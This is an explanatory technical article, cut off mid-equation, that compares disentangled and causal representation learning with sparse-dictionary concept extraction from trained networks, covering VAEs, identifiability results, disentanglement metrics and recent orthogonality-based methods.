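# Disentangled and causal representation learning compared with extracting concepts from trained networks

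## What does each approach try to recover?

Disentangled representation learning and post-hoc concept extraction are two ways of expressing what a neural network has learned as separate parts that people can understand. Disentangled representation learning and the newer, related field of causal representation learning train a network so that its internal variables correspond to things that vary in the world, such as the colour of an object or the tense of a sentence. Concept extraction starts with a network already trained for another purpose, such as predicting the next word of a text, and breaks its internal states into simpler pieces. Researchers in both fields use the terms "representation" and "feature", but often mean different things by them.

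A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for a particular input is its activation, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron. A representation is the way a network turns inputs into such lists. What a network has learned is rarely stored in a single neuron. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, describes this knowledge as spread over a pattern of activations across many neurons, so we can't simply look up where a network stores the size of an object.

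### A world of white shapes

The computer-generated images in *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) are a simple example. Each shows a single white square, ellipse or heart, in one of 6 sizes, at one of 40 angles, and in one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. The dataset contains every combination exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (The dataset lists colour as a sixth property, but its only value is white.) Each image measures 64 by 64 pixels, according to *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021), so it is a list of 4,096 numbers, although five numbers are enough to describe what it shows.

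Those five properties are the factors of variation, meaning properties that can change separately in the data. To anyone who sees only the pictures, they are also latent variables, which are unobserved variables assumed to have generated the observations.

Pixels describe this world badly because no pixel stands for position or size. Moving the heart one step to the right changes a single factor, but it flips pixels all along the heart's outline. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) describes the same problem in a more realistic setting, photographs of faces. A person's identity and expression both affect the pixels, and identity can dominate them even when the goal is to recognise expression.

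### Working back to what generated the data

The standard way to write this down is

$$x = g(z), \qquad z \in \mathbb{R}^n,\quad x \in \mathbb{R}^d,\quad n \ll d.$$

Here $x$ is the observation, $z$ is the vector of latent variables and $g$ is the mixing function, the unknown process that turns latent variables into observations. In the shape images, $d$ is 4,096, $n$ is 5 (with the kind of shape coded as a number) and $g$ is a drawing program. For a photograph, $g$ would be the physics of light, surfaces and lenses. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the process as drawing a random value of $z$ and then drawing a random observation $x$ given that $z$, which allows for noise.

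*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) adds the condition that $g$ be injective, so that two different settings of $z$ never produce the same image. The shape images break this condition because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn. It is therefore impossible to tell from a picture of a square which of four angles the program used. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) avoided this problem by keeping only angles between 0 and 90 degrees, which left 184,320 images, a quarter of the set.

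The learner has to invert $g$ by mapping $x$ to a vector $r(x)$. That vector is a disentangled representation if each coordinate, or small group of coordinates, tracks one factor of variation. If the heart gets bigger, for example, one coordinate changes and the others stay the same. Allowing groups makes sense because angles wrap around, and two coordinates describe a circle more naturally than one. Locatello and colleagues treat this as the field's shared intuition and add that no formal definition is widely accepted yet.

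The intuition behind disentangled representation learning can be traced to *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent that aimed to "identify and disentangle the underlying explanatory factors" behind sensory data. In the review's example, light interacts with the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces, and shadows create the illusion of an edge where no object ends. A representation that kept lighting separate from shape should be much less likely to mistake a shadow for the edge of an object.

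Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from a related goal, invariance. An invariant feature is designed to ignore certain changes, as a shape recogniser might ignore position. That works if one knows beforehand which changes are irrelevant, but often one doesn't, because the same representation may later serve several tasks. A robot that has to pick up the heart, for example, needs the position that the shape recogniser threw away. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) says that separating the factors would almost solve the learning problem, since a new task would probably depend on only one or a few of them and a learner could find those quickly.

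The review also makes an assumption about the world, that different factors tend to change independently of one another. Often they don't. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, point out that a fork and a knife may tend to appear together, and one might still want a representation that treats them as two things. In their formulation every latent variable has an equation of its own,

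$$z_i := m_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, u_i),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ (the "parents") are the variables that directly cause $z_i$, $u_i$ is a noise term, and $m_i$ is the mechanism that combines them. If no variable has any parents, the factors are independent, and most of the older work on disentanglement falls under that special case. So do the shape images, because every combination occurs exactly once. Suppose, though, that someone rewrote the drawing program so that large shapes sank towards the bottom of the picture. Size would then be a parent of vertical position, and a causal representation would have to contain both variables and the arrow between them.

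The direction of the arrow matters only when someone acts on a variable rather than just observing it. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Closing them is an intervention, a deliberate change to a variable, and a model that has learned only associations can be badly wrong about its effects. With the sinking shapes, enlarging a shape lowers it, but dragging it down by hand does not change its size. We can't tell from the correlation between size and height which of these changes will affect the other variable.

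Schölkopf and colleagues want latent variables to support intervention and planning as well as description, and to stay useful when conditions change. Their argument for transfer relies on modularity. If each equation describes a separate mechanism in the world, a new environment should alter only a few equations, and a learner can reuse the rest without further training.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* distinguishes causal representation learning from two established programmes, causal discovery and causal reasoning. Causal discovery starts from variables that have already been measured, such as the columns of a medical table, and looks for the causal relations between them. Causal reasoning starts from a full or partial causal model and uses it to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Causal representation learning starts from low-level data such as pixels and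 has to find the variables as well as the relations. Schölkopf and colleagues do not expect full recovery in general. Which variables a method can extract, and how finely it divides them, depends on the interventions and changes of condition in the data.

### Taking apart a network that already exists

Researchers who extract concepts instead start with a network that was trained without regard for readable coordinates, and try to find out what it represents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this with a small language model at the AI company Anthropic. Reading the neurons one at a time works badly because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

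They looked for directions instead. A direction is a fixed recipe over all the neurons of a layer: so much of this one, a little less of that one, minus some of a third. The model behind the search is

$$h \approx D f, \qquad h \in \mathbb{R}^p,\quad D \in \mathbb{R}^{p \times m},\quad m > p.$$

The vector $h$ is the activation of a layer with $p$ neurons. $D$ is the dictionary, and each of its $m$ columns is a direction, known as an atom. The code $f$ holds one weight per atom and is sparse, which means that nearly all the weights are zero for any given input. (Bricken and colleagues also add a constant vector, which only shifts the origin.)

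When a dictionary has more atoms than the layer has neurons, there are always many ways to write the same activation as a weighted sum of atoms. Sparsity favours those with few non-zero weights. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals three times the first atom plus four times the second, but it also equals five times the third. Sparsity favours using the third atom alone because that takes one non-zero weight instead of two.

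A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the layer has dimensions. Researchers use overcomplete dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. They usually find $D$ and $f$ with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations in this form. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active for each token, the word or fragment of a word that such a model processes at one step.

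Bricken and colleagues consider a dictionary good if people can describe when each feature is active, if the feature's effects on later layers fit that description, and if the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. With such a dictionary, one could watch for a particular feature while the network runs, or change the feature's value to change the network's behaviour predictably. These conditions concern the network and how people read it, and they don't require a feature to match anything in the process that generated the data.

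### Factors belong to the data, features to the network

| | $x = g(z)$ | $h \approx Df$ |
|---|---|---|
| What it accounts for | An observation, such as an image | One layer's activation |
| What is unknown | Latent variables $z$ and mixing function $g$ | Code $f$ and dictionary $D$ |
| How many parts | Few (5 for the shape images) | Many, more than the layer has dimensions |
| For a single input | Every latent variable has a value | Most weights are zero |
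| How the parts combine | In almost any way, usually non-linear | By weighted sum |

A factor of variation is part of the process that generated the data, so it exists whether or not anyone trains a network. A feature is a direction or subspace in a network's activations, and a different network trained on the same data might not have it.

The two equations do connect. A network computes its activation from the observation, $h = \varphi(x)$, so substituting one model into the other gives

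$$D f \approx \varphi(g(z)).$$

Every weight in $f$ depends on the latent variables, but indirectly, through the mixing function and then everything the network has learned. Training a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction and few active atoms. It does not reward an atom for following one factor and ignoring the others.

A network's features may not match the factors that generated its data. A network trained to name the shape in each image may discard position, which leaves that factor with no feature. Or it may develop a direction for "sharp corner near the top", which depends on shape, angle and position and so corresponds to no single factor. A network could represent horizontal position along one direction, as a number that grows from left to right, or with 32 directions, one for each column. Researchers can check for these mismatches in the shape images because the factors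 are recorded. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), for instance, predicts the value of each factor from the layers of a model already trained on the images. Nobody has a comparable record of the latent variables behind the text of the internet.

The third term, "concept", means a property that people can name and recognise, and researchers judge features against concepts. "Size" is a concept and also a factor of the shape images. The Golden Gate Bridge is a concept too, and Templeton and colleagues found a feature for it in Claude 3 Sonnet. They use "features" to mean the meaningful concepts that a network represents as directions. This usage is convenient, but it makes the match between features and concepts true by definition, when researchers ought to test it.

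Bengio and colleagues noticed that some researchers treated a network's hidden units as latent random variables, while others treated them as steps in a computation. They observed that the difference had been less noticeable in one-layer models, where the mathematics of the two views was nearly the same, and that it became sharper with depth. Bricken and colleagues later asked whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They take no firm position, but lean towards thinking that features have some existence beyond individual models.

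### Identifiability

A customer pays £5 for a coffee and a bun. Any two prices that add up to £5 fit the receipt, and more receipts for the same order would not show the price of each item. The next day, two coffees and a bun cost £8. If the prices have not changed, a coffee costs £3 and a bun costs £2.

With both receipts and the assumption of stable prices, the prices are identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to specified harmless changes. These include rescaling, such as writing £3 as 300 pence, and reordering, such as listing the bun first. Rescaling and reordering are also the usual harmless changes for latent variables. For example, it doesn't matter whether a learned representation puts size in its first or fourth coordinate.

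Mixing the factors is a problem because no coordinate then tracks a single one. For example, two diagonal coordinates locate a shape as precisely as a horizontal and a vertical one, but sliding the shape sideways changes both. The field's central worry is whether anything in the data rules out such alternatives. Locatello and colleagues prove that unlabelled observations cannot rule them out without further assumptions.

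Even someone who had the drawing program could not read the square's angle off the picture, because the picture does not contain it. This problem is separate from identifiability, which concerns the harder case of a learner who has neither $g$ nor $z$ and must infer both from $x$.

Two choices of the dictionary $D$ might rewrite the same activations about equally well, so one can also ask whether a dictionary is unique. A proof that only one sparse dictionary fits a given layer would show that its atoms are the right description of that layer's activations under the stated assumptions. It would not show whether any of the atoms matched a factor in the world.

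### Interpretable by design or after the fact

An inherently interpretable model is trained so that its predictions pass through parts people can read. For example, a model could first estimate a shape's size and position, then compute its answer from those numbers with a short formula. Post-hoc interpretability means explaining a model after training, usually without changing it. The dictionary equation is post-hoc. Bricken and colleagues describe the same choice for superposition, where researchers can either try to build networks without it or decompose ordinary networks that have it.

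Disentanglement does not by itself make a model inherently interpretable. If an encoder produces five disentangled coordinates and a large opaque network takes them as input, people can understand the network's inputs without knowing how it reaches its answer.

Post-hoc methods work on networks that other people have already trained, including the large language models now in use. However, the reconstruction $Df$ only approximates the activation $h$. The explanation leaves out the difference $h - Df$, which the network still uses in its computation. When predictions actually pass through the readable parts, there is no such remainder, but the designers have to build those parts in before they know what the network would otherwise have learned.

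## Can factors be learned from unlabelled data alone?

A program that draws images can record every factor behind them, but photographs come without such a record, so researchers have tried to learn factors from the images alone. They have mainly used the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a few noisy numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They hoped that compression, or requiring the numbers to be statistically independent, would make each number correspond to one factor.

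### The variational autoencoder

A VAE consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. For an image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each learned coordinate $c_j$. The coordinate's value is the mean plus noise, $c_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The decoder receives only $c$ and has to rebuild the image. Training adjusts both networks to maximise, on average over the images,

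$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(c\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid c)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;-\; \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)}_{\text{cost of information}}.$$

Here $p(x\mid c)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, so the first term is high when reconstructions are good. In the second term, $q(c\mid x)$ is the encoder's noisy output for one image, and $p(c)$ is the prior, a fixed distribution in which all coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution lies from the second, and is zero only when they are the same. With Gaussians it is a sum of one cost per coordinate:

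$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

If a coordinate has $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every image, it adds nothing to the KL penalty, but it gives the decoder only noise. An image with $\mu_j = 2$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$ adds 3.8 nats in that coordinate. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) Using a coordinate lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds.

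The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues published in 2017, multiplies the penalty on information by a number $\beta$, usually larger than 1. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) compared it with an ordinary VAE on images of a blurred dot with two factors, its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four coordinates, and at some points a small change in a coordinate made the dot jump. The β-VAE, with $\beta = 150$, used two coordinates, and small changes in them moved the dot by small amounts.

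Burgess and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the decoder sometimes mistaking one image for another. This happens because a heavy penalty on information makes the noisy codes of different images overlap. The mistakes add least to the reconstruction error when images with neighbouring codes look alike.

Smoothness alone doesn't determine which way the axes point, since two diagonal axes would be just as smooth. Burgess and colleagues hypothesise that the axes align with the factors because some factors matter more to the reconstruction than others, so the best amount of noise differs between them, and the encoder can only set noise levels separately for each coordinate. Suppose the best standard deviations are 0.1 for position and 0.5 for size. The noise then forms a narrow upright ellipse. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the ellipse lies diagonally, and independent noise in each coordinate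 can't produce a diagonal ellipse. The best substitute is worse by about 0.96 nats per image. If both standard deviations were equal, the ellipse would be a circle and turning it would make no difference.

To test part of this, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors of the white shapes and slowly raised the amount of information it could transmit. Below 5 nats, it transmitted only position. It added size from about 6 nats, and shape and angle later. So factors differ in value, as the hypothesis requires. But horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares of the information, so the argument gives little reason to separate those two.

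### Penalising dependence

Raising $\beta$ also makes reconstructions worse. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced the damage to one part of the KL term. Averaged over the data, the term contains the mutual information $I(x;c)$, which is the amount that the coordinates reveal about the image. A larger $\beta$ penalises that too, although the decoder needs it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average into three terms:

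$$I(x;c) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(c)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(c_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c_j)\,\|\,p(c_j)\big).$$

The distribution $q(c)$ describes the pooled codes of the whole dataset. The middle term, the total correlation, measures how far $q(c)$ is from the distribution the codes would have if their coordinates were independent, and it is zero exactly when they are. For two Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.51 nats. The last term keeps each coordinate's individual distribution close to the prior.

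Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE and Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE both put extra weight on the total correlation and leave the weights of the other terms unchanged. The reasoning is that if the true factors vary independently, a code with one factor per coordinate has independent coordinates, so pushing the coordinates towards independence should push the code towards the factors.

The two methods differ mainly in how they estimate the penalty. Computing it exactly would require a pass through the entire dataset. FactorVAE trains an extra network to tell real codes from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different image. If it can't tell them apart, the coordinates are close to independent. β-TCVAE uses a formula on each small batch of images and needs no extra network. Both papers report a better balance between separation and reconstruction than the β-VAE gave.

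Kim and Mnih also pointed out that low total correlation is not sufficient for disentanglement. A code of independent noise has zero total correlation but carries no information about the image, so the penalty makes sense only alongside good reconstruction. Even then, independence does not resolve the most important ambiguity.

### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

Suppose that position and size are independent standard Gaussians, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

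$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each new variable has variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Their covariance is $\tfrac12(\operatorname{Var} z_1 - \operatorname{Var} z_2) = 0$, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent standard Gaussians. This also follows from the density, which is proportional to $\exp(-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2)$ and so depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation does not change.

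Suppose the program $g$ draws an image from $z$, and a second program takes $u$, rotates it back to $z$ and then calls $g$. Given independent standard Gaussians as input, both programs produce the same images with the same probabilities, but their factors are different. Increasing position by 1 while holding size fixed changes $u_1$ and $u_2$ by 0.71 each. A representation that matches $z$ perfectly therefore mixes the factors in $u$, and vice versa. More images would not help to tell which factors are the right ones, because the two programs generate identical distributions of images. Total correlation would not help either, because it is zero for both $z$ and $u$.

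*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that this extends beyond Gaussians. For any two or more independent continuous factors $z$ that have a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor almost everywhere.

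The proof bends each factor into a Gaussian, rotates, and bends back. Let $F_i$ be the cumulative distribution function of factor $i$, so that $F_i(z_i)$ is the fraction of cases with a value no larger than $z_i$. This fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Applying the inverse cumulative function $\Phi^{-1}$ of the standard Gaussian turns it into a standard Gaussian:

$$G_i(z_i) = \Phi^{-1}\big(F_i(z_i)\big), \qquad f(z) = G^{-1}\big(A\,G(z)\big).$$

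$A$ is a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries. $G$ transforms the factors into independent standard Gaussians, $A$ preserves that distribution, and $G^{-1}$ restores the original one. By the chain rule, the derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $z_j$ is $A_{ij}$ times two non-zero numbers, so it is never zero where it is defined. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many such functions.

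For example, let both factors be uniform between 0 and 1, and take the point (0.84, 0.50). Converting each coordinate to a standard Gaussian gives about (1, 0), rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.76, 0.76). Together, these steps map the unit square onto itself and keep the distribution uniform, whereas a 45-degree rotation alone would not map the square onto itself.

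The theorem doesn't strictly cover the white shapes, because their factors take finite lists of values rather than having a density, but a simpler argument does. Every combination of values occurs exactly once, so any reshuffling of the 737,280 combinations matches the frequencies in the data equally well. Most reshufflings are absurd, but excluding them requires an assumption about the world and the model, such as that similar images should get similar codes. Researchers call such built-in preferences inductive biases.

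Hyvärinen and Pajunen had established the underlying difficulty in 1999 for independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. Independence is enough to find the sources if the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, but not if the mixing can be any non-linear function. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and claim that their explicit construction of two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other is new.

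### Measuring disentanglement

The usual scores for evaluating these methods compare the learned coordinates with the recorded factors, so they require labels even if training did not.

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor $z_k$ it takes the two coordinates that reveal most about the factor and subtracts the lesser amount from the greater:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(c_{j_k}; z_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(c_j; z_k)}{H(z_k)}.$$

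$K$ is the number of factors, and $c_{j_k}$ is the most informative coordinate for factor $k$. Dividing by the entropy $H(z_k)$, the total uncertainty about the factor, keeps the score between 0 and 1. A high score requires each factor to be encoded in only one coordinate.

Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores in 2018, known together as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One first trains a predictor for each factor and records how important each coordinate was to it. Call the importance of coordinate $j$ for factor $k$ $R_{kj}$. Then

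$$D = \sum_j \rho_j\Big(1 + \sum_k P_{kj}\log_K P_{kj}\Big), \qquad C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Big(1 + \sum_j Q_{kj}\log_J Q_{kj}\Big).$$

$P_{kj}$ is $R_{kj}$ divided by the total for coordinate $j$, $Q_{kj}$ is $R_{kj}$ divided by the total for factor $k$, $\rho_j$ is coordinate $j$'s share of all importance, and $J$ is the number of coordinates. Disentanglement $D$ is 1 if each coordinate helps predict only one factor, and completeness $C$ is 1 if only one coordinate helps predict each factor. Informativeness is the predictors' error, so lower is better.

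The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one coordinate, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the best result, and averages the correlations without regard to sign:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\operatorname{corr}(z_k, c_{\pi(k)})\big|.$$

Two small examples show the differences. In the first, a model stores a heart's size in one coordinate and the cosine and sine of its angle in two others. In the second, a model stores two independent Gaussian factors after the 45-degree rotation.

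| | Size in one coordinate, angle in two | Two factors rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.50 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 0.68 | 0 |
| DCI informativeness (error) | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The model with the circle loses half its MIG because cosine and sine give equal information about the angle, even though many people would call this model disentangled. The rotated model mixes all the factors but still scores 0.71 on MCC, because each coordinate has a correlation of $1/\sqrt2$ with each factor. With four factors mixed equally, the score would be 0.5, so an MCC means little unless one knows the number of factors. Both models have zero prediction error because no information is missing.

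A model can also get a perfect score without capturing every factor. The measure introduced with the β-VAE is a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying which factor was held fixed across pairs of images. Kim and Mnih found a model that captured position and size but ignored the angle, and it still scored 100% because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination.

### The study of 12,000 models

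Besides proving their theorem, Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, two variants of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the information limit. They trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. This produced more than 12,000 models, all with the same network architecture and ten coordinates, which they scored with six measures.

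The methods' score ranges overlapped heavily. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed, which sets a run's random starting conditions, accounted for the remaining 41%, more than the choice of method did. A run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

Locatello and colleagues could not reliably recognise the lucky runs without labels. They found no consistent link between the disentanglement scores and measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and estimated total correlation. They also tried choosing settings on a labelled dataset and using them on another. The chosen setting matched or beat a randomly picked model in 59.3% of trials when the disentanglement measure stayed the same, and in 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the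 measure changed too. The figure was 80.7% when both the dataset and the measure stayed the same.

The penalties did what their formulas require, though in an unhelpful place. As the penalty grew, the total correlation of the noisy codes generally fell, but that of the means generally rose. People normally use the means as the representation. (One of the DIP-VAE variants, which directly penalises correlations between the means, was the exception.)

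The study covered a limited range of settings. The team fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with others, and it deliberately held the architecture constant. Locatello and colleagues later extended the work to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, including real images of a robotic arm, and reported that the measures disagree systematically. The result has held up well for the methods of 2018. In 2026, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer retrained three of them with ten seeds each in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. On 3DShapes, a set of rendered coloured objects, the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.30. On the white shapes, even the best of the three methods averaged only 0.30.

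### Does disentanglement help with later tasks?

Researchers wanted separate factors largely because they expected later tasks to need fewer training examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors from each representation, then dividing their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have higher ratios. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models were well disentangled.

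How much separate factors can help also depends on the classifier, and the study used two. Logistic regression computes weighted sums of all the coordinates, so it can undo a rotation by changing its weights, and no rotation should put it at much of a disadvantage. Gradient-boosted trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they have more to gain from separate factors, but they showed no reliable gain either.

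Researchers have claimed benefits for these methods from the start. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) claimed that an early VAE of this type could reason about unseen objects. By 2019, Locatello and colleagues knew of several successful applications but doubted whether disentanglement was the cause. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues were more positive in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), which lists studies that had found disentanglement useful for abstract visual reasoning, for fairness and on robotic data. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) addressed the related topic of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar factors.

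Separate factors are probably more useful when a system has to act on the representation than when it only has to read it. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without touching a nearby knife. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it moves both, although a classifier with access to all the coordinates could still locate the cup.

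### Where the missing bias comes from

The theorem rules out success on arbitrary data, but a model could still succeed on data whose structure matches its biases, as Locatello and colleagues noted in both papers. VAEs do better than chance on simple images, so they must have some useful bias.

Simon and colleagues argue that VAEs disentangle because of the pressure towards independent coordinates combined with the form of the encoder's noise, and that independence alone is not enough. A normalizing flow, an invertible network that also maps data to independent Gaussians, is under the same pressure, yet ordinary flows don't disentangle. VAEs also add separate noise to each coordinate, which is what penalized the diagonal ellipse. Simon and colleagues cite earlier proofs, by Reizinger and colleagues in 2022 and Allen in 2024, that this kind of noise favours decoders with orthogonal effects.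 In such decoders, small changes in two different coordinates alter the image in perpendicular directions, if the image is treated as a long list of numbers.

They checked the explanation by removing the pressure towards orthogonal effects while keeping the pressure towards independence. To do this, they replaced the β-VAE's separate noise with a flexible distribution that can take diagonal shapes, and kept the architecture and training procedure the same. If independence alone were responsible, the extra flexibility should have helped. But on the white shapes, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 and MIG from 0.11 to 0.04. On 3DShapes, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 and MIG from 0.23 to 0.06. All five measures dropped on both datasets, though the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because results differed widely between seeds.

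Requiring factors to have orthogonal effects helps rule out rotated descriptions. Suppose that small changes in $z_1$ and $z_2$ alter the image in perpendicular directions, by amounts $a$ and $b$. After the 45-degree rotation, the inner product of the two effects is $(a^2 - b^2)/2$, up to sign. This is zero only if $a = b$, so the rotated description fails this requirement unless $z_1$ and $z_2$ change the image equally strongly.

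### Unsupervised disentanglement in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, researchers still considered the general problem unsolved. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) called fully unsupervised learning of identifiable causal representations an open challenge when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Evaluation also still relied on labels. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequences such as video, automates finding which coordinates hold which factor, but needs labelled data to do so.

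Several papers from 2026 claim stronger results. All replace assumptions about how the factors are distributed with assumptions about how the factors affect the observations.

Simon and colleagues turn orthogonal effects into a theorem. If every factor affects the data orthogonally to every other, and all combinations of factor values can occur, then the data determine the factors up to reordering and a rescaling of each one, which may be non-linear. The factors need not be independent. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for instance, but a heated room on a mountain shows that they can come apart. The condition on combinations deals with the case $a = b$. Turn a square by 45 degrees and it becomes a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate occurs only with a middling value of the other. (There are also smoothness conditions, and one that rules out effects visible only when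 several factors change together.)

They then trained 720 flows on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions, with three, six or nine factors. Flows with a penalty for non-orthogonal effects often recovered the factors almost perfectly. Flows without the penalty fitted the data equally well but consistently failed to find the factors, as expected from the rotation argument.

Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the impossibility claims, but it is consistent with the 2019 theorem, which allows for success under extra assumptions such as these. The assumptions must also hold for real data, and they may not hold even for the white shapes. Take an ellipse that leans to the right, from bottom left to top right. Moving it right brightens pixels along its lower right edge and darkens pixels along its upper left edge. Moving it up does the opposite to many of the same pixels.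 The two effects are therefore far from perpendicular, even though horizontal and vertical position are clearly distinct factors.

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, applied the same idea to CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Their penalty compares the lengths of the effects with the volume they span,

$$\sum_i \log \|J_i\| - \log |J| \;\geq\; 0,$$

where $J_i$ is the change in the image per unit of coordinate $i$ and $|J|$ is the volume of the box whose edges are these changes. For edges of given lengths the volume is greatest when they are perpendicular, and then the penalty is zero. Up to 150 of the learned features came out the same across training runs with different seeds. Carefully tuned β-VAE variants managed at most 16, and plain flows none.

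That is a large improvement on the dependence on random seeds that Locatello and colleagues had exposed. Galperin and Köthe distinguish it from recovering the true factors, however. They aim only for features that recur across training runs, because nobody knows the true process behind photographs of faces, and they call their interpretations of those features tentative. They also suspect that a strictly orthogonal model can't fit every dataset, so they apply the penalty softly.

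Zheng and colleagues use another kind of structure, the set of observed variables that each factor affects. They point out that with Gaussian factors, no test based only on the distribution of the learned coordinates can detect a rotation. Suppose that one factor affects three observed variables and a second affects two others, for a total of five links. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate affects all five variables, for a total of ten. Choosing the rotation with the fewest links recovers the factors up to order and sign, provided that no two factors affect exactly the same variables and that effects don't cancel by coincidence.

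Footprints may overlap, or one may contain another, so the condition is weaker than earlier ones of its type. It can still fail in simple cases. If the observed variables are pixels, the horizontal and vertical positions of a white shape have the same footprint, because each can change any pixel that the shape can reach. The method also resolves only a rotation, so something else must first reduce the unknown non-linear mixing to a rotation. In Zheng and colleagues' main setting, a network does this by learning to predict the code of one observation from the code of the observation before it. This training needs pairs of observations from a process that unfolds in time, so a set of separate images is not enough.

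## What extra information makes causal factors recoverable?

In the imaginary drawing program whose large shapes sink, size and height are distinct factors, but they are not independent. Let $z_1$ be a shape's size and $z_2$ its height in the picture, both measured from their averages, and suppose the program computes

$$z_1 := u_1, \qquad z_2 := -z_1 + u_2,$$

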